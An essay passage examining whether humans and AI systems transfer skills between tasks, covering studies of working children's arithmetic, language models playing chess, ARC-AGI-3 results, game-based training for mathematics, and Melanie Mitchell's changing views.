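Schoolchildren in Delhi had the opposite problem. In written division, 56 percent of them succeeded, compared with 15 percent of the working children there. But at a pretend market stall, only about 60 percent of the schoolchildren worked out the right price, even with pen and paper and unlimited time. Only 1 percent of them solved an applied problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

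This wasn't a training experiment, and the two groups differed in other ways. For instance, the schoolchildren in Delhi were on average a full grade ahead. That weakens comparisons between the groups, but it doesn't explain why the same child could calculate change and then fail at easier sums on paper.

The paper's title is a little too strong, though. The Delhi schoolchildren got 96 percent right when the team described a sale as a word problem. The working children also applied some of their skill to new sales. In Delhi, 96 percent of them could price their usual goods at the usual price, 88 percent could do it at a different price, and 69 percent could do it when a second item was added. Some of that last drop must come from the longer calculation. Still, Mitchell described human transfer as automatic, and these children often needed help that neither the market nor the school had given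 them.

### Why people learn video games quickly

Near transfer still happens in daily life. Someone who can drive one car can usually drive another, and Mitchell's own examples, such as Ping-Pong and tennis, are also near transfer. People also learn new video games quickly. When DeepMind compared SIMA 2 with human newcomers to Minecraft and ASKA, the newcomers worked out how the games behaved within two or three tasks.

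Much of this speed comes from what players know before they start. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed only the graphics of a simple platform game. In some versions, a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. In others, players couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects, or things that behaved alike looked different. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the hardest versions.

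Very general knowledge turned out to be especially important, such as the expectation that the world contains objects and that similar-looking things behave similarly. A network with random weights starts without this knowledge, so it has to learn from the pixels that a ladder is an object, and it can't infer from a picture of a ladder that ladders can be climbed.

Someone who needs a new task done today can reasonably count an adult's decades of experience as an advantage over such a network. But comparing the two to test which has the better way of learning has the same weakness as comparing a five-year-old with AlphaGo Zero, because only one side has years of earlier learning to draw on.

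Twenty minutes is still very fast compared with the days or weeks of play that Atari networks of the time typically needed, so prior knowledge about what is on the screen probably isn't the whole explanation. But players of the scrambled game still knew that keys move a character and that games have goals. Because nobody can remove all of an adult's earlier learning, it is hard to say how much of the remaining advantage comes from a better way of learning.

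### Learning other things without losing chess

The chess-club example is therefore weak evidence that people transfer skills to distant tasks. A child who spends a year on chess mostly gets better at chess. But Mitchell's contrast between people and AlphaGo doesn't depend entirely on such transfer. The child can go on to learn reading, swimming and the piano without forgetting how to play chess, and the chess trials give no reason to doubt this. AlphaGo's network had no comparable way to add new skills, and further training on another task could have overwritten what it had learned about Go.

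Some researchers think learning new things quickly is a better goal for AI than generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't really general, because people are good only at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for their survival and at similar ones. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who is far weaker than chess programs that aren't particularly hard to write. Hassabis has objected that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

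Goldfeder and colleagues propose to judge AI systems by how fast they acquire new skills. This preserves much of Mitchell's criticism, since a system that starts every task from random weights discards anything that might have helped it learn faster. How AlphaZero rates depends on whether one counts its nine hours of chess training, which look very fast, or its 44 million games, which look very slow. Goldfeder and colleagues want learning to be both fast and efficient, but they leave open how to weigh hours against games.

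## General-purpose models that play games, and Mitchell's later views

General-purpose models have made it much easier to give a machine a new game. Most are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. A person can describe the rules, write out the position and ask for a move. Nobody has to replace any layers of the network, because a language model can write down a move in any game that has a notation, even a new one.

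The model's weights stay fixed while it plays. Anything it works out about the game stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, which includes the rules, the moves so far and its own notes. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the text includes a few worked examples. If the game is new to the model, good play counts as zero-shot transfer. It is hard to know whether a game is new, because a model trained on much of the internet has already processed a lot of writing about chess and most other games.

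These models also do more than play games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports scores of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. A wide range of good scores doesn't show transfer, just as good scores on 57 Atari games didn't. Models like Astra train on mathematics, code and computer use, so they may have learned each one separately. To find out whether training on mathematics improved Astra's cybersecurity results, OpenAI would have to train a second copy without the mathematics and compare the two.

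### How well language models play chess

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025 to rank general-purpose models by having them play each other. Chessdom reported that in the first chess ranking, the models received the game as text and had no tools. No software checked whether their moves were legal before they played them. Each pair played more than 40 matches. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament that accompanied the ranking.

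Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings by February 2026, and that their written reasoning used familiar chess ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Those ideas fill chess books, so the models seem to be using what people have written about chess to play it. AlphaGo could not have learned anything from a book about Go. Still, the models are applying knowledge about chess to chess, which doesn't show that a model can carry a skill from one game to another.

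First place in such a table also says little about absolute strength, because the ratings are relative. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Lanctot describes a system for continuously ranking language models across ten games, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Each player gets a strength $s$, and the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in three games out of four. Multiplying every strength by ten wouldn't change the predictions, so strengths can be compared only within the group of players that produced them. Lanctot's system also balances the games against one another so that a quick game doesn't dominate the overall ranking.

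*ChessArena* (2026) gives a better idea of absolute strength. It tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The study came out before GPT-6, and newer models may well do better, but the models tested were far weaker than specialised programs such as AlphaZero. Further training on chess substantially improved a small model, Qwen3-8B, and brought it close to much larger ones. As with SIMA 2, training on the game added a lot of skill that general knowledge had not supplied.

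People who want the strongest possible player of a game still train a program specifically for that game. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (October 2026) summarised a report on Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. After 163 million games of self-play, Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. It uses AlphaGo's method, with a second network added to guess the hidden pieces.

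### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

Chess is a poor test of transfer for a model that has trained on so much writing about it. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using games that its designers invented. The test comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet. According to Chollet (2026), the games use no language and require no knowledge beyond very basic ideas, such as that of an object.

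The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions the player uses at each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

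ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since one unlucky early choice could put such a tight target out of reach. People can solve all of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 percent, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck on a level.

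The models' scores rose remarkably fast in 2026:

| Date | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | ARC Prize's own set-up | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own set-up | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

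The December figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and they differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories.

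Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this difference as a reason to discount the higher score, which goes too far. The second harness supplied no knowledge of the games, and the weights were the same in both tests. The harness kept the model from losing its earlier reasoning, a problem the human players didn't have. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same problem. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the memory features turned on.

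Some harnesses give models more help. One, built by Zeng and colleagues, prompts models to write a program describing how the game works, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99 percent on the public games. People had designed part of how the models learned, much as people had chosen AlphaGo's tree search.

Astra also learned these games from very little play. At its highest reasoning setting, with the memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after models could solve the games. AlphaZero needed millions of games to master chess, while Astra could work out an unfamiliar game during its first attempt. Part of its method is visible in its notes, where it invented a compact shorthand for object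 positions, inferred rules and planned steps. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others for fighting and avoiding patrols.

This is strong evidence of transfer, because Astra had not practised these games and worked them out using something it had learned elsewhere. It is less clear how far the skill transfers. Anyone can play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a developer could train a model on them or on imitations, and the unpublished games would then be new examples of a familiar kind. ARC Prize also notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of real life. And what Astra learns about a game goes into its context, so playing doesn't add to its weights the way a year at chess club adds to what a child knows.

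### Can games make a language model better at mathematics?

The chess-club parents Mitchell describes hope more specifically that practice at a game will improve thinking in other subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) examined a similar idea in machines. They trained language models by self-play on simple games, then tested them on mathematics and general reasoning.

They used three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a version of poker with three cards) and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a fairly small open model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. One copy of the model played both sides. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the training reinforced the reasoning and moves that led to a win.

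One difficulty is that the two sides may not have equal chances. Whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side says less about the quality of the reasoning. The group therefore kept a running average $b$ of the results for each game and each side, and trained on the difference

$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is the result of the game. If the first player wins most of the time, another win from that side has only a small effect on the weights, while a win for the second player has a large one. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

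After the model trained on Kuhn poker alone, its scores rose by 8.6 percent in mathematics and 8.4 percent in general reasoning, although the game training contained no mathematics problems. Training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games by expert players helped less. Playing against itself also worked better than playing against a fixed opponent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a stronger model that had already learned to reason at length, improved by only 2 percent on average.

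*Play to Generalize* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with a model that takes in images as well as text. After training on Snake, in which a growing snake has to avoid crashing, and on a puzzle about rotated objects, the model did better on mathematics questions with pictures. Snake helped more with coordinates, and the rotation puzzle helped more with angles and lengths, as the common-elements theory of transfer would predict.

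These gains are far larger than anything the careful chess trials found in children. But the games may have drawn out a skill the models already had rather than taught them a new one. Kuhn poker can't have taught Qwen any algebra, so the model must have learned its mathematics from text before it played any games. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games strengthened general habits of reasoning, such as going through the possible cases one at a time and working out the expected value of a choice. Those habits could help with a mathematics problem, but the model's training text probably already contained many examples of them.

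In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics questions but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Because the random rewards carried no information about mathematics, the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families. *SPIRAL* used a different model and real game results, so the same thing may not have happened there, but the experiment shows that a large jump in a Qwen model's mathematics score is weak evidence that it has learned something new.

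The chess trials had a similar problem until researchers gave the control group a new activity too. The equivalent here would be to train a second copy of the model for just as long on a dull task that also requires written reasoning. Comparing the game-trained model with the model without game training on one attempt per problem isn't enough either. If that model could solve the same problems when allowed a hundred attempts, the games mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

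The 2 percent gain for the stronger model also suggests that the games mostly drew out existing ability, since that model had less unused skill. This would still be useful, and it is a kind of far transfer. But the models probably carried over a habit of working carefully and little skill at poker.

### What Mitchell has said since

In her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell broadened her argument from AlphaGo to progress in AI generally. She argued that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, so every impressive program looks like a step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Her examples of such programs were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, the language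 model that OpenAI released in 2020.

Mitchell's warning was a good one for game-playing programs, but in hindsight she was wrong to apply it to GPT-3. Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt a task it had never specifically trained for after seeing a few examples in its context. It often did badly, but this was an early form of the ability she had said was missing. Today's general-purpose models also grew out of the same approach, with far more training, whereas nobody built a general system out of Deep Blue.

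The same paper called transfer a "still-open problem" and an ability fundamental to human learning. Her later studies test transfer more directly in language models. In work with Martha Lewis published in 2025, she gave people and GPT models simple letter puzzles, such as seeing how one string of letters changed and then changing another in the same way. When the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, people still did well, while the models' scores fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on harder versions because people struggled too.

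Mitchell's study with Claire Stevenson and others, *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like people can?* (2026), used the distinction between near and far transfer. Children, adults and language models solved letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and then with a list of arbitrary symbols. The children and adults easily applied the same idea to the new alphabets, but the models did not. This is good evidence for Mitchell's view, and a much fairer comparison than AlphaGo against a kindergartner, because both the people and the models could do the original task. The study's weakness is that its models dated from 2024, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can change in six months.

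Her group's 2025 study of visual puzzles had more mixed results. The puzzles test 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, by showing a few examples of a grid changing and asking how the next one will change. GPT-4 had solved about a third of them in 2023. In the 2025 study, o3 solved about three quarters when the grids were given as text, roughly as many as people did. But when the group asked for the rule behind each answer, o3 gave the intended one considerably less often than people and more often relied on a surface pattern that happened to fit. When the grids were given as images, o3 solved less than a third, although it often described the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the model grasped the rules with text and understated it with images.

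In her December 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell argued that models beat people on many tests of thinking but still fail at real tasks in ways that people don't. In March 2026 she told the writer Benjamin Riley that dealing with novelty requires models of how the world works and an ability to draw analogies, and she doubted that language models "yet have that kind of capacity" (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She also agreed that people aren't especially general in many respects, and said that human generality comes more from living among others than from individual intelligence. This is a shift from the chess-club passage, which credits the individual child.

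In the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded Mitchell that about five years earlier she had said such machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to any other domain, and asked whether this was still true. She replied that the earlier system was built for one Atari game, whereas language models are "trained on everything", so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". She no longer knew how to talk about transfer for such a system, especially in mathematics. She did say that the models are good at combining ideas from different areas, which she was willing to call creative. She admitted that she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could get this far.

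Her answer explains why a mathematics result is hard to interpret, but it is too pessimistic about testing transfer. Researchers can make up a new alphabet or a new game, as her own group and ARC Prize have done, and test a model on it without knowing everything the model trained on. In the same interview, she herself recommends testing models on novel variations of a task. She didn't say what result would persuade her that a language model had transferred a skill. The interview came out before Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which are directly relevant to whether models can transfer skills.

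Mitchell still doubts that success in one field leads to success in others. She asked Strogatz whether machines taking over pure mathematics would mean that they will take over everything, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led nowhere in particular. She treated that kind of question as settled in 2021, but now leaves it open. Her current research is about how to answer it. She lists two papers for NeurIPS 2026, one on measuring the acquisition of new skills in abstract reasoning and one on distinguishing real competence from good performance on a test.
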